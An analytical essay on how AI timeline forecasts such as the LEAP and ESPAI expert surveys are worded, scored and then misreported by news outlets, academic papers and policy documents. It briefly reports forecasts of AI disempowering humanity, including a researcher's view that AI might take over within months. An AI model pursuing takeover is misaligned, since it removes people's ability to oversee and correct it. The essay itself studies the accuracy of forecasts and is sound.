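As in ESPAI, the question is about feasibility, not adoption. An ability counts only if it costs no more than a suitable professional's salary for the same working time and the AI is about as reliable as people who do the task for a living. Progress could be slow in robotics and rapid in programming, so respondents had to judge which scenario matched best overall.

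### A share of the panel or a chance of rapid progress

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario. They contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But the experts had estimated a share of votes, not a probability.

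In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the blogger titotal points out that the survey report contained three versions of the question. The table shows how someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might rationally answer each one.

| Question | Where it appeared | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress by the end of 2030? | Main text of the report | 23% |
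| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote, as titotal reads it | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey | 35% |

The 36% allows for a panel that makes mistakes. Suppose our respondent thinks the panel has a 90% chance of settling on "rapid" if progress really has been rapid, and a 20% chance of doing so if it hasn't. The total is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%.

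For the share, suppose the panel has 57 members, and the respondent expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress has been rapid and 11 if it hasn't. (The post has 13 instead of 11, but its results follow from 11.) No single answer is right in both cases, so the best one depends on how the organisers score it. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error, which penalises an answer by the square of its distance from the result. If r is the probability of rapid progress, a and b are the votes expected with and without it, and x is the answer, the expected penalty is

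r(a − x)² + (1 − r)(b − x)².

This is smallest when x = ra + (1 − r)b. Here x is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20 people, which is 35% of the panel.

If the penalty were simply the distance, the best answer would be 11 people, or about 20%, for anyone who gave rapid progress less than an even chance. A respondent who put the chance at 5% would therefore write the same number as one who put it at 45%.

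The scoring rule also resolves a puzzle in Bouchard's (2025) *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, the post that started the dispute. Bouchard imagines asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. They will nearly all agree, so the result will be close to 0% or 100%, and she couldn't see what someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should write. Under squared error, that person should write 51%, because the formula returns r when the panel is unanimous. Asking for a share of votes is therefore a good way to get a probability when nobody will dispute the outcome, but whether AI progress has been "moderate" or "rapid" is much easier to dispute.

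The answer can equal the respondent's real belief even if he or she doesn't fully trust the panel, because errors in the two directions can cancel out. Titotal's claim that the two match only with complete trust is therefore slightly too strong. If 10% of the panel would miss rapid progress when it had happened, and 3% would see it when it hadn't, a respondent who thought rapid progress 23% likely should still answer 23%. But when someone thinks rapid progress unlikely, even a small tendency for the panel to see it where it hasn't happened pushes the answer up.

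The published 23% could reflect very different beliefs about AI progress. Under titotal's assumptions about the panel, a careful respondent who wrote 23% would give rapid progress only about a 6% chance. If 5% of the panel would err in either direction, the respondent's own estimate would be 20%. A respondent could also write 23% because they feel sure that AI will end up between the moderate and rapid scenarios and that about a quarter of the panel will round up to rapid.

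Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. The question runs to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and doesn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, used the result to argue that Bouchard should raise her own estimate. He later admitted under her post that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that each scenario would get the most votes. The original description was accurate for any respondents who wrote down how likely they thought rapid progress was, but nobody knows how many did.

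### The replies and the correction

The LEAP team asked about a panel's verdict because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of the scenario itself couldn't be marked right or wrong. LEAP's organisers want to find out which groups forecast well, and they can score forecasts against a count of the panel's votes. A commenter under titotal's post adds that researchers often ask what other people will say because respondents may be more honest about others than about themselves.

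Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also argued that the method separates a person's fixed opinions from their forecast of expert judgement. His example is a stubborn man called Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's own verdict would be worthless, but he might still predict his colleagues' votes quite well. titotal replies that one number can't separate the two. A respondent who expects half of the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will recognise it if it happens, or may think the panel will vote at random.

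Karger's other defence was that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism did not affect them much. He seems to be right about the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, since it also drew on forecasts for white-collar jobs and mathematics. If anything, titotal's arithmetic strengthens that finding, because the experts' real belief in rapid progress was probably below 23%. But titotal is right that only a handful of the survey's 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that people were likely to quote this question alone.

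Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they referred to the best match among three options. By 2 December 2025 the team had rewritten the passages to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change in its launch post, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the corrected wording when he summarised the results on his blog that month. The new wording is accurate, but readers can no longer learn from it how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

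Karger and colleagues also changed the question. In a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, they asked respondents for the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice, and told them to allow for disagreement among the experts. The average for rapid progress was 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. These numbers should be lower than LEAP's, because an option with about a quarter of the votes rarely comes first. For example, someone certain that the panel would split 30%, 45% and 25% should give "rapid" a 25% share but no chance of winning. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference.

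The LEAP panel answered an abridged version of that survey in February 2026. The median expert gave rapid progress 20%, and the middle half of answers fell between 10% and 30%, both the same as in 2025. If the abridged version kept the new wording, this suggests that many panelists didn't distinguish between a scenario's share of the votes and its chance of winning. But Karger and colleagues' questionnaire showed respondents the average answers from 2025, which may have kept the new answers close to the old ones.

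Even though the question used the better wording, Karger and colleagues write in their key findings that the average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, without mentioning that the economists were predicting how a panel would vote.

### An ambitious "slow" scenario

Bouchard's main objection was that even the slow scenario comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do a good deal of paid work, produce songs as good as a major label's and, in some homes, unload the dishwasher. Someone who expects AI to stall has no lower option to choose. Respondents may also take the slow scenario as a baseline and raise their own expectations.

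Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that respondents were asked for the best match, and that the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three if AI fell short of it. He added that people with low expectations could express them elsewhere in the survey, and some did. When Murphy and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society by 2040, experts gave an average chance of 16% that it would matter no more than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder. That question concerns impact rather than ability, so it is only a rough check.

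Tereick also thought the answers counted against a strong effect. If respondents had found the slow scenario wildly optimistic, they would surely have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it. Bouchard replied convincingly that if 95% had gone to the slow scenario, one could equally have said that respondents had seen through the framing. The result from a single wording therefore can't show how much the wording mattered. ESPAI's team had to ask about both tasks and occupations to learn how much the forecasts differed. A similar test would give half of the panel a slow scenario in which AI barely improves. Murphy said that LEAP was running experiments on framing, but he didn't say that this was one of them.

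Her evidence that the scenario is too ambitious is less convincing. She cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst who expected general-purpose humanoids around 2035. Both forecasts concern more capable machines than the slow scenario's robots, which work in only some homes and need occasional help. In LEAP's later forecasts, from spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In the slow scenario, AI completes only about half of the eight-hour freelance jobs, so at least the programming part of the scenario now looks modest.

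According to Murphy, some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025. Two people who disagree only about what AI can do today may therefore give different answers about 2030. Murphy's team had tested versions of the question with a section on current abilities, but a longer survey causes other problems. Tereick accepted that an extra option for progress slower than all three scenarios might have helped.

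### AGI by a majority vote

LEAP first asked for an AGI date in its eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Respondents gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

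The answer here is actually a probability, which avoids the main confusion of 2025, but it still combines a forecast about AI with one about the panel. It also can't be scored the way the 2030 question can, because few of today's panelists will be around to vote in the 2090s.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

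The institute's heading for these results gives a median forecast of 2050, without the condition. But half of an 80% chance is only 40%. Treating the medians as one person's answers, the chance of AGI is

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050, and 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065.

The chance would therefore reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. ESPAI's 2047 is an overall forecast, but LEAP's 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so the two dates aren't directly comparable.

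### How the definition affects the date

To count as AGI in LEAP, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that isn't mainly physical. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The table compares this definition with ESPAI's task question. The last column is inferred from the wording, because no experiment has measured the effects.

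| | LEAP, 2026 | ESPAI's task question | Effect of LEAP's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 90% in each occupation | Every task | Earlier |
| Physical work | Excluded | Included | Earlier |
| Cost | Up to five times that of human labor | Less than human workers | Earlier |
| Standard | Better than the 90th-percentile professional | Better than human workers | Probably later |
| Availability | On the market | Feasible | Later |
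| Judge | A majority of the panel | None | Probably later |

The required share of tasks could matter most. If an accountant's job consists of 20 equally important tasks, AI can fail at two and still meet the 90% threshold. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, going from 90% to 99% of human tasks added 25 years to the median forecast, so a LEAP question about every task might well have produced a much later date. But the 90% threshold applies to each occupation separately, so a system that did 95% of the tasks in most office jobs but only 85% of a judge's would fail.

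If the definition of AGI leaves out physical work, AGI can arrive before any robot can wire a house or operate on a patient. This should make the forecast date earlier, but perhaps by less than one might expect, because many of the jobs that ESPAI's respondents expected to be automated last involve little manual work.

The cost limit probably has a smaller effect. For work a person does for $60 an hour, an AI could cost $300 under LEAP's limit but would have to cost less than $60 under ESPAI's. If running costs halved every year, they would fall from $300 to $60 in a little over two years.

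A footnote in the same post describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That could mean beating the best person in a field, which is harder than beating the top tenth. The footnote also omits the cost limit and the condition that every occupation must qualify, and both omissions would make the milestone easier to reach. Someone who quotes 2050 with the footnote's definition attaches the date to a different event.

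LEAP's date is slightly later than ESPAI's, even though three of the differences between them clearly make LEAP's milestone easier. Allowing for the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century would make the date later still. LEAP's respondents may have been more sceptical than ESPAI's, or the parts of the definition that make the milestone harder may have outweighed the rest. The answer format is unlikely to be the reason, because LEAP asked for years, and asking for years produced the earlier dates in ESPAI.

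### The same question nine months later

In the same wave, LEAP repeated a question from 2025, separate from the one about scenarios, without changing its scale. Any difference between the two sets of answers is therefore better evidence that experts changed their minds. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card, level 8 a technology of the century such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Respondents divided 100% among the levels that AI might reach by 2040.

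The institute compared the answers of people who had taken part both times:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts and closed about half of the gap between the two groups. The expected level stayed within one point of where it started for 74% of participants, rose by more than that for 15% and fell by more than that for 11%. The level that people thought most likely changed more noticeably. Among experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

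These shifts can't be due to new wording, but they don't show how far the forecast date for AGI would have moved, because LEAP had no question about that date in 2025. A forecaster might also raise their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 because companies were adopting it faster, without expecting AGI any sooner.

The next two waves covered the risks and benefits of AI and used progress scenarios differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from wave 10 in June and July 2026, respondents made forecasts assuming that a given scenario had come true. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Respondents can answer such questions without estimating how likely either scenario is or how a panel will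 vote. But Bouchard's objection still applies if the slow scenario remains the lowest one, because there is then no separate forecast for a future in which AI stalls.

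## What do academic papers and news reports leave out?

LEAP's own researchers misdescribed their 23% figure and corrected the description within a month. Most forecasts are retold by more people than that, because readers presumably meet them in an abstract, a news story or someone else's paper. A full account of ESPAI's date for all tasks would mention the 50% chance, the condition that science continues undisturbed and that the question was about what machines could do. It would also give the much later date for occupations and say how widely the respondents disagreed.

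### Papers that cite the 2023 survey

Adamczewski looked at the first 20 Google Scholar results for works citing the January 2024 preprint and noted which of the survey's numbers each one gave.

| Numbers in the citing work | Works |
|---|---|
| Task date only | 6 |
| Task date and occupation date | 1 |
| Occupation date only | 0 |
| Other results (extinction risk, or two narrow tasks) | 2 |
| None | 11 |

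Only seven of the works gave either date, but they lean heavily toward the task date. If the six authors or teams who gave a single date had each picked it by tossing a coin, the chance that all six picked the same date would be 1 in 32. The preference is therefore probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Six out of seven is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to almost 100%.

Even that interval assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. Google Scholar ranked the results, all 20 works date from 2024, and two of them are apparently versions of the same paper. Adamczewski also recorded only which dates each work gave, not whether it kept the 50% or the condition about science.

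He suspects that publishing two dates lets readers pick the one that suits them. Three of the six works with only the task date are about catastrophic or existential risk, a subject that seems more pressing if advanced AI is close. But the reasons may be more mundane. The task date comes first in the abstract, more than twice as many people answered that question, and "every task" sounds more like the usual idea of human-level AI. AI Impacts also published only the task date when it first announced the 2022 results. Seven papers are too few to tell which reason matters most.

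### The 2016 survey in the news

Journalists who covered the first edition were often better than the academics at giving both dates, but worse at including the probability. The table compares the paper's abstract with three articles: Axios' *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans* (2017), the World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* (2017) and Big Think's *Here’s when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus*.

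| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 50% chance in 45 years | 50% chance in 120 years |
| Axios | 50% chance in 45 years | 50% chance in 122 years |
| World Economic Forum | 50% chance in 45 years | "fully automated in the next 120 years" |
| Big Think | AI better at "pretty much everything in about 45 years" | "expected in under 125 years" |

The World Economic Forum's mistake probably came from rearranging a sentence. In the abstract, a single "50% chance" covers both forecasts, with tasks first and jobs second. The Forum's writer put jobs first and attached the 50% only to tasks. Readers would have concluded that experts were sure about jobs and undecided about tasks, when the respondents were much more sceptical about jobs. The writer at Axios avoided this mistake and seems to have read further into the paper, because the 122-year figure Axios reported appears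 in the body, not the abstract.

Headlines omitted the probability more often than the article text did. Digital Journal's *By 2060 experts predict AI will beat us at everything* includes the 50% chance in its first sentence. Government Technology's *How soon will artificial intelligence beat humans at our own game?* gives the answer "in about 45 years" directly under the headline.

Omitting the 50% probability makes a forecast sound more certain, while confusing feasibility with adoption changes what it predicts. In a Business Insider article, Weller and Gould (2017) told readers not to expect "a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027", and described 2027 and 2053 as the years in which AI was "slated to take over" trucking and surgery. The researchers had given even odds that a machine *could* drive a truck by 2027, not that haulage firms would have replaced their drivers by then.

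Axios kept both probabilities but added its own claim that machines "will rapidly become superior to humans" once they can do every task. ESPAI had asked about this in 2016, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of being able to do every task, and only a 50% chance within thirty years. Grace and colleagues give these figures in a table comparing the survey's three editions.

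Some writers put more emphasis on the late date or the experts' fallibility. ScienceAlert told readers that AI would probably be capable of almost any job by 2140, then asked how far to trust the experts behind that forecast. It noted that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was already beating the world champion at Go, when the experts had supposedly given AI an even chance of doing so in about 12 years. Big Think made the same argument and credited it to *MIT Technology Review*.

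This criticism also leaves out a condition. AI Impacts' 2016 questionnaire asked when AI could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo had played vastly more games than any person could. The researchers answered in the middle of 2016, a few months after AlphaGo had beaten the leading player Lee Sedol, so they can hardly have thought that a win without this limit on training was 12 years away. Their answer about Go therefore isn't evidence that they were poor forecasters, though they may well have been.

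The blog Slate Star Codex (2017) was unusual in discussing how widely the answers varied. Its author had often heard that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050, and he pointed out that a few dozen respondents were certain it would arrive by then. He advised readers to "be less certain about this kind of thing", which is a fair reading of the data and doesn't depend on any one year.

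### Omissions that began in the abstract

The bare dates that journalists gave for truck driving and surgery were already in the abstract of the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. They wrote that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans" at such work and put a year in brackets after each example, without explaining that this was the year by which the chance reached 50%. They also wrote of "automating all human jobs", although the questionnaire had asked whether machines could be built to do them. The condition about science is missing from the abstract and from the articles by Axios, the World Economic Forum and Big Think.

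The team's next abstract, in Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint, was more careful. It began the task forecast with "If science continues undisrupted", gave the 10% dates as well as the 50% dates, and described occupations as "becoming fully automatable". VentureBeat repeated the condition almost word for word, and Allwork.Space (2024) quoted the whole sentence. These are only a few articles, but they suggest that reporters will repeat a qualification if it is in the sentence they are likely to copy. The abstract still omitted the requirement that machines be cheaper than people, and its phrase about machines "outperforming humans in every possible task" could describe either feasibility or adoption.

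Even careful reporters can repeat a paper's mistakes. The Norwegian site cw.no published one of the better accounts of the 2023 survey, with both dates and both definitions. But it reported that all but four of the 39 narrow tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within a decade. The correct number of exceptions is six. The mistake came from the preprint, which has "all but four" in one paragraph and lists the six slower tasks in the next.

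Researchers have measured how exaggeration passes from press releases into health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011 with the journal papers behind them and with 668 news stories about the same studies. They looked for three ways in which the releases and stories went beyond the papers.

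| Exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling readers to change their behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were several times as likely to exaggerate when the university's press release had already done so. Journalists added their own exaggerations in 10% to 18% of cases, but much of the exaggeration in the news had already appeared in the press releases. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the news stories to exaggerate. A press officer and a journalist might independently exaggerate the same exciting result.

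Sumner and colleagues used the published paper as their standard of accuracy, so their method would also miss some of the problems with ESPAI. A reporter who wrote in 2017 that AI would be "automating all human jobs" would have matched the ESPAI paper's abstract but misdescribed the questions the surveyed researchers had answered.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys in the news

A few months after the 2022 edition, the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) summarised several expert surveys. It was a clear improvement on the Forum's robot article because its opening noted "significant disagreement" among experts. The opening also reported that 90% of them "believe it's plausible" that AI could transform the world within 100 years. That figure is harder to interpret, because one reader will take "plausible" to mean a 5% chance and another 60%.

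VentureBeat's headline on the 2023 edition gave the task date, rounded down from 23 years to 20. The article's main passage on the results gave both the 10% and 50% dates for tasks but only the 10% date for occupations. A reader of that passage alone would see 10% dates of 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and would reasonably think the two forecasts were a decade apart, when their 50% dates are 69 years apart.

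Allwork.Space used the opposite date in its headline, which gave a 50% chance that AI "will automate all human jobs by 2116". The headline kept the probability but left out that the forecast was about feasibility. The distant date also fits poorly with the article's first sentence, which describes widespread job automation as "on the horizon". The writer took the story from the technology site ZDNET and placed Grace and her colleague Harlan Stewart at the University of California at Berkeley. They actually work for AI Impacts, which is in the city of Berkeley but isn't part of the university. The mistake is harmless in itself, but it lends the survey the authority of a university affiliation that the two don't have.

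The survey made news again when the journal version appeared in October 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* kept the 50% and the word "feasible" in the text, but one of its headings read that human-level AI might arrive "Decades Earlier Than Expected". "Decades" was accurate for the occupation forecast, which had moved by 48 years, but the task forecast had moved by only 13. Researchers had answered the survey two years earlier, in October 2023, and the "dramatic shift" that PYMNTS described took place between 2022 and 2023.

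### "Half of AI researchers"

ESPAI's most widely repeated result may be the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of AI wiping out humanity. Sundin, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, complained that the claim was spreading so vigorously that it was becoming a factoid. His main objection was that the question behind it had a response rate of 4%.

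The claim comes from the 2022 survey's question about people failing to control advanced AI. According to Grace and colleagues, 162 people answered it, with a median answer of 10%, so at least half did give 10% or more. But they were estimating the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is broader than extinction alone. Another 149 people answered the question that didn't specify a cause, and their median was 5%. A writer citing that question could have said, just as accurately, that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less.

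Sundin's 4% is correct as arithmetic, since AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 people and 162 is 3.8% of that. But it combines two very different things:

share of contacted people who took the survey × share of those who answered this question = 17% × 22% ≈ 4%.

Only the 17% is a response rate in the usual sense. The 22% is low largely because AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, which makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. With 162 answers, the margin of error on "half" is about plus or minus eight percentage points.

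Grace answers the same criticism in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. Of the people who took the 2023 survey, 97% answered some version of one of the two questions that mention extinction, and 95% answered some version of the other. People who see that a single version has a few hundred answers tend to overlook the other versions. Grace also calculates that even if everyone who left early or skipped the later question had been less worried than everyone who answered, the true medians would be at the current 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the answers, which are both still 5%.

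Her figures are for 2023, however, and the claim dates from 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. If everyone who dropped out that year would have given less than 10%, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 50% to about 37% (0.50 × 0.73). That worst case is unlikely. In 2023, when nearly everyone finished, 51% gave at least 10% on the same question.

Answers from a larger group in 2022 also support something close to the claim. When 559 people divided 100% among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 48% of them gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. By 2023 that share had dropped to 38%. The 2023 abstract gives a range of 38% to 51% across the four wordings, so "half" is the top of the range. Sundin was right that writers had stretched the result, but the claim depends more on which question a writer chooses than on the small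 number of answers.

The preprint contains a slip here too. Grace and colleagues write in one place that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance", but they label their graph of the same numbers "10% or higher". The difference matters because so many people typed exactly 10%. The median was 10% and only 51% of respondents gave 10% or higher, so fewer than half must have given more than 10%.

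After the 2023 survey, the number in the headlines became 5%. IT Brew (2024) called it the experts' "average estimate". It was the median, which is loosely a kind of average, but most readers will think of the mean. The means for the four wordings were much higher, at 9%, 14%, 16% and 19%, because a minority of respondents gave very large probabilities. IT Brew reported the narrow tasks better, giving each date as the number of years until a 50% chance.

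Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised those headlines and the survey behind them. Its headline states the exaggeration as fact, while the line underneath suggests only that the survey "may have been biased" towards alarm. The *FAQ* contains some evidence against a strong bias, including the vague invitation and the 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject. Grace also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before extinction came up even as an example.

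Karanam, of University College London, contrasts the "extinction narratives" in the press with a survey of nearly 4,000 researchers, most of whom were worried about more tangible problems. The two findings are compatible, since someone who names misinformation as their main concern in answer to an open question can still put a 5% chance on extinction when asked for a probability. ESPAI's respondents seem to fit this pattern, as 86% of those asked thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

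### A forecast from November 2026

Forecasts that don't come from surveys lose their conditions in the same way. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group was reacting to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

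The six authors forecast two milestones. The nearer is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The other is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Nine days later, the website Defense One ran a story by John Croxton on expert forecasts (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*), which the government technology site Nextgov also carried.

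| | Milestone | When | How likely | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, text | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, text | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% | Presumably the same |
| Lifland and colleagues, title | "Intelligence explosion" | In 2027 | "Looks like" it "will happen" | None |
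| Croxton, headline | "Superintelligent AI" | "As soon as next year" | "May" | None |

Croxton's headline is more cautious than the forecasters' own title. "May" leaves room for doubt, and an attentive reader can tell from "as soon as" that next year is the early end of a range. But the headline doesn't show how much of the range lies later. A 35–65% chance of arrival before 2028 also means a 35–65% chance of no arrival by then. Even for the nearer milestone, the models in the post give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and the forecasters warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors.

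"Superintelligent AI" is a third milestone, beyond the two that the authors concentrated on. The headline has some basis in the post, where one simple model points to superintelligence in about a year if improvements in AI software can feed on themselves. But the post itself defines the later of its two main milestones inconsistently. Near the top, the milestone is AI that can "automate all white-collar work", and further down it is AI that is better than top experts "at virtually all tasks". The first definition is about jobs and leaves out manual work, while the second is about tasks and seems to include it. ESPAI's respondents gave dates 69 years apart when the wording changed from tasks to occupations.

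The missing condition matters more than it would for ESPAI, because the forecasters want it to fail. They argue that a pause or a marked slowdown in frontier AI development is "incredibly urgent", and their dates describe what they expect if nobody acts on that advice. Suppose a reader accepts a 50% chance of the later milestone before 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The reader's overall probability is then

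0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The headline's reference to "experts" also leaves out a good deal of disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026) gathered reactions to the METR estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time* the day before Croxton's story appeared. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Another part of the post is headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

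## How do policy documents use the forecasts?

Officials have more room than journalists to explain a forecast, and they can put caveats in footnotes. Two UK government papers from October 2023 draw on ESPAI and similar surveys: *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, and its annex, *Future risks of frontier AI*, by the Government Office for Science. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* comes from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* isn't an official text, but the research organisation RAND addressed much of its advice to US policymakers. It wrongly describes the occupation question as being about deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses LEAP.

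| | UK government, discussion paper | UK government, annex | ITU | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | ESPAI's tasks, and a similar survey | Human-level AI, several surveys | ESPAI's tasks | ESPAI's tasks and occupations | LEAP's, on a mathematics test |
| Date | 2035 | 2040–2068 | Early 2030s; 2047 | 2047; 2116 | 2027; 2030 |
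| Probability | Over 10% | 50% | 25%; 50% | Only the word "median" | 50% |
| Condition that science continues | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Does not apply |
| Feasibility, not adoption | Missing | Missing | Missing | Wrong for occupations | Does not apply |
| Disagreement among respondents | Only with other researchers | Yes | Only among public figures | Yes, in general terms | Not for this forecast |
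| Figure taken from | The surveys | The surveys | A review of forecasts | The journal article | LEAP's report |

All four documents that use ESPAI omit its condition that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. This omission matters more in a policy paper than in a news story, because governments can disrupt science themselves. For example, a minister considering a long ban on AI research would be relying on a forecast that arguably assumes no such ban.

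Only the RAND team gave the occupation date. The preference for the task date that Adamczewski found in academic papers therefore seems to extend to policy documents, though neither these five documents nor his twenty papers were a random sample.

### One date, two arguments

Policy documents have used the same survey date, 2047, to support opposite points. ITU cites it as an example of a "slower trajectory" than the one predicted by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had said AGI could be five to ten years away, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had suggested a date before 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites it as evidence that forecasts have moved from the middle of the century "toward the near term". Both uses are fair, since 2047 is later than the executives' dates but 13 years earlier than the date from the previous survey.

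However, ITU's comparison mixes different definitions. ITU defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed people at the full range of *cognitive* tasks, whereas ESPAI's task question also covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Some of the gap between the executives and the researchers may come from these definitions rather than from different expectations.

The UK government discussion paper argues for more research into AI risk. It reports that in some surveys the median respondent gave "a greater than 10% chance" of human-level machine intelligence by 2035. Quoting a low probability and a near date makes sense in an argument for investigating a danger early. Someone arguing that the research could wait could have quoted the 50% date from the 2022 ESPAI, which AI Impacts gave at the time as 2059.

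The claim about 2035 is roughly right. In the 2016 ESPAI, the median date for a 10% chance was 2031 among respondents who gave years, and the median probability reached 10% at 2036 among those who gave probabilities. The next paragraph of the discussion paper is more misleading. It reports that "many, if not most, other researchers" do not expect AI to match people generally within twenty years, as though they disagreed with the researchers in the surveys. But someone who gives a 10% chance within twenty years doesn't expect it to happen in that time either, so the typical respondent in 2016 could have agreed with both statements.

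The claim about 2035 has an unusually thorough footnote. It lists the three surveys behind the figure (the 2016 and 2022 ESPAIs and the one by Zhang and colleagues) with their response rates, and notes that critics attacked the 2022 edition for its rate of 17%. It also notes that checks for response bias in the other two found little, though unmeasured differences could remain. Those two had response rates of about 20%, so the criticism applies to them almost as strongly. The footnote gives 406 respondents for 2016, whereas AI Impacts counted 352, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

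*Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a Congressional Research Service report for members of Congress, used experts' supposed agreement to help set general AI aside. It said that "experts generally agree" that general AI is many decades away, then turned to the growing commercial interest in narrow AI. The passage gives no date or probability. ESPAI's first results, published the year before, gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025. "Many decades" is a reasonable summary of the first figure, but a member of Congress would not have guessed the second from it. The word "agree" is harder to defend because the researchers' answers varied widely.

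### A range of dates

The UK government annex describes the uncertainty best of the five. It reports that surveys from 2011 to 2022 estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068, with "significant inter-subject variation". It warns that the surveys are hard to compare because they used different questions and definitions, and that some had small samples, poor design or possible selection bias.

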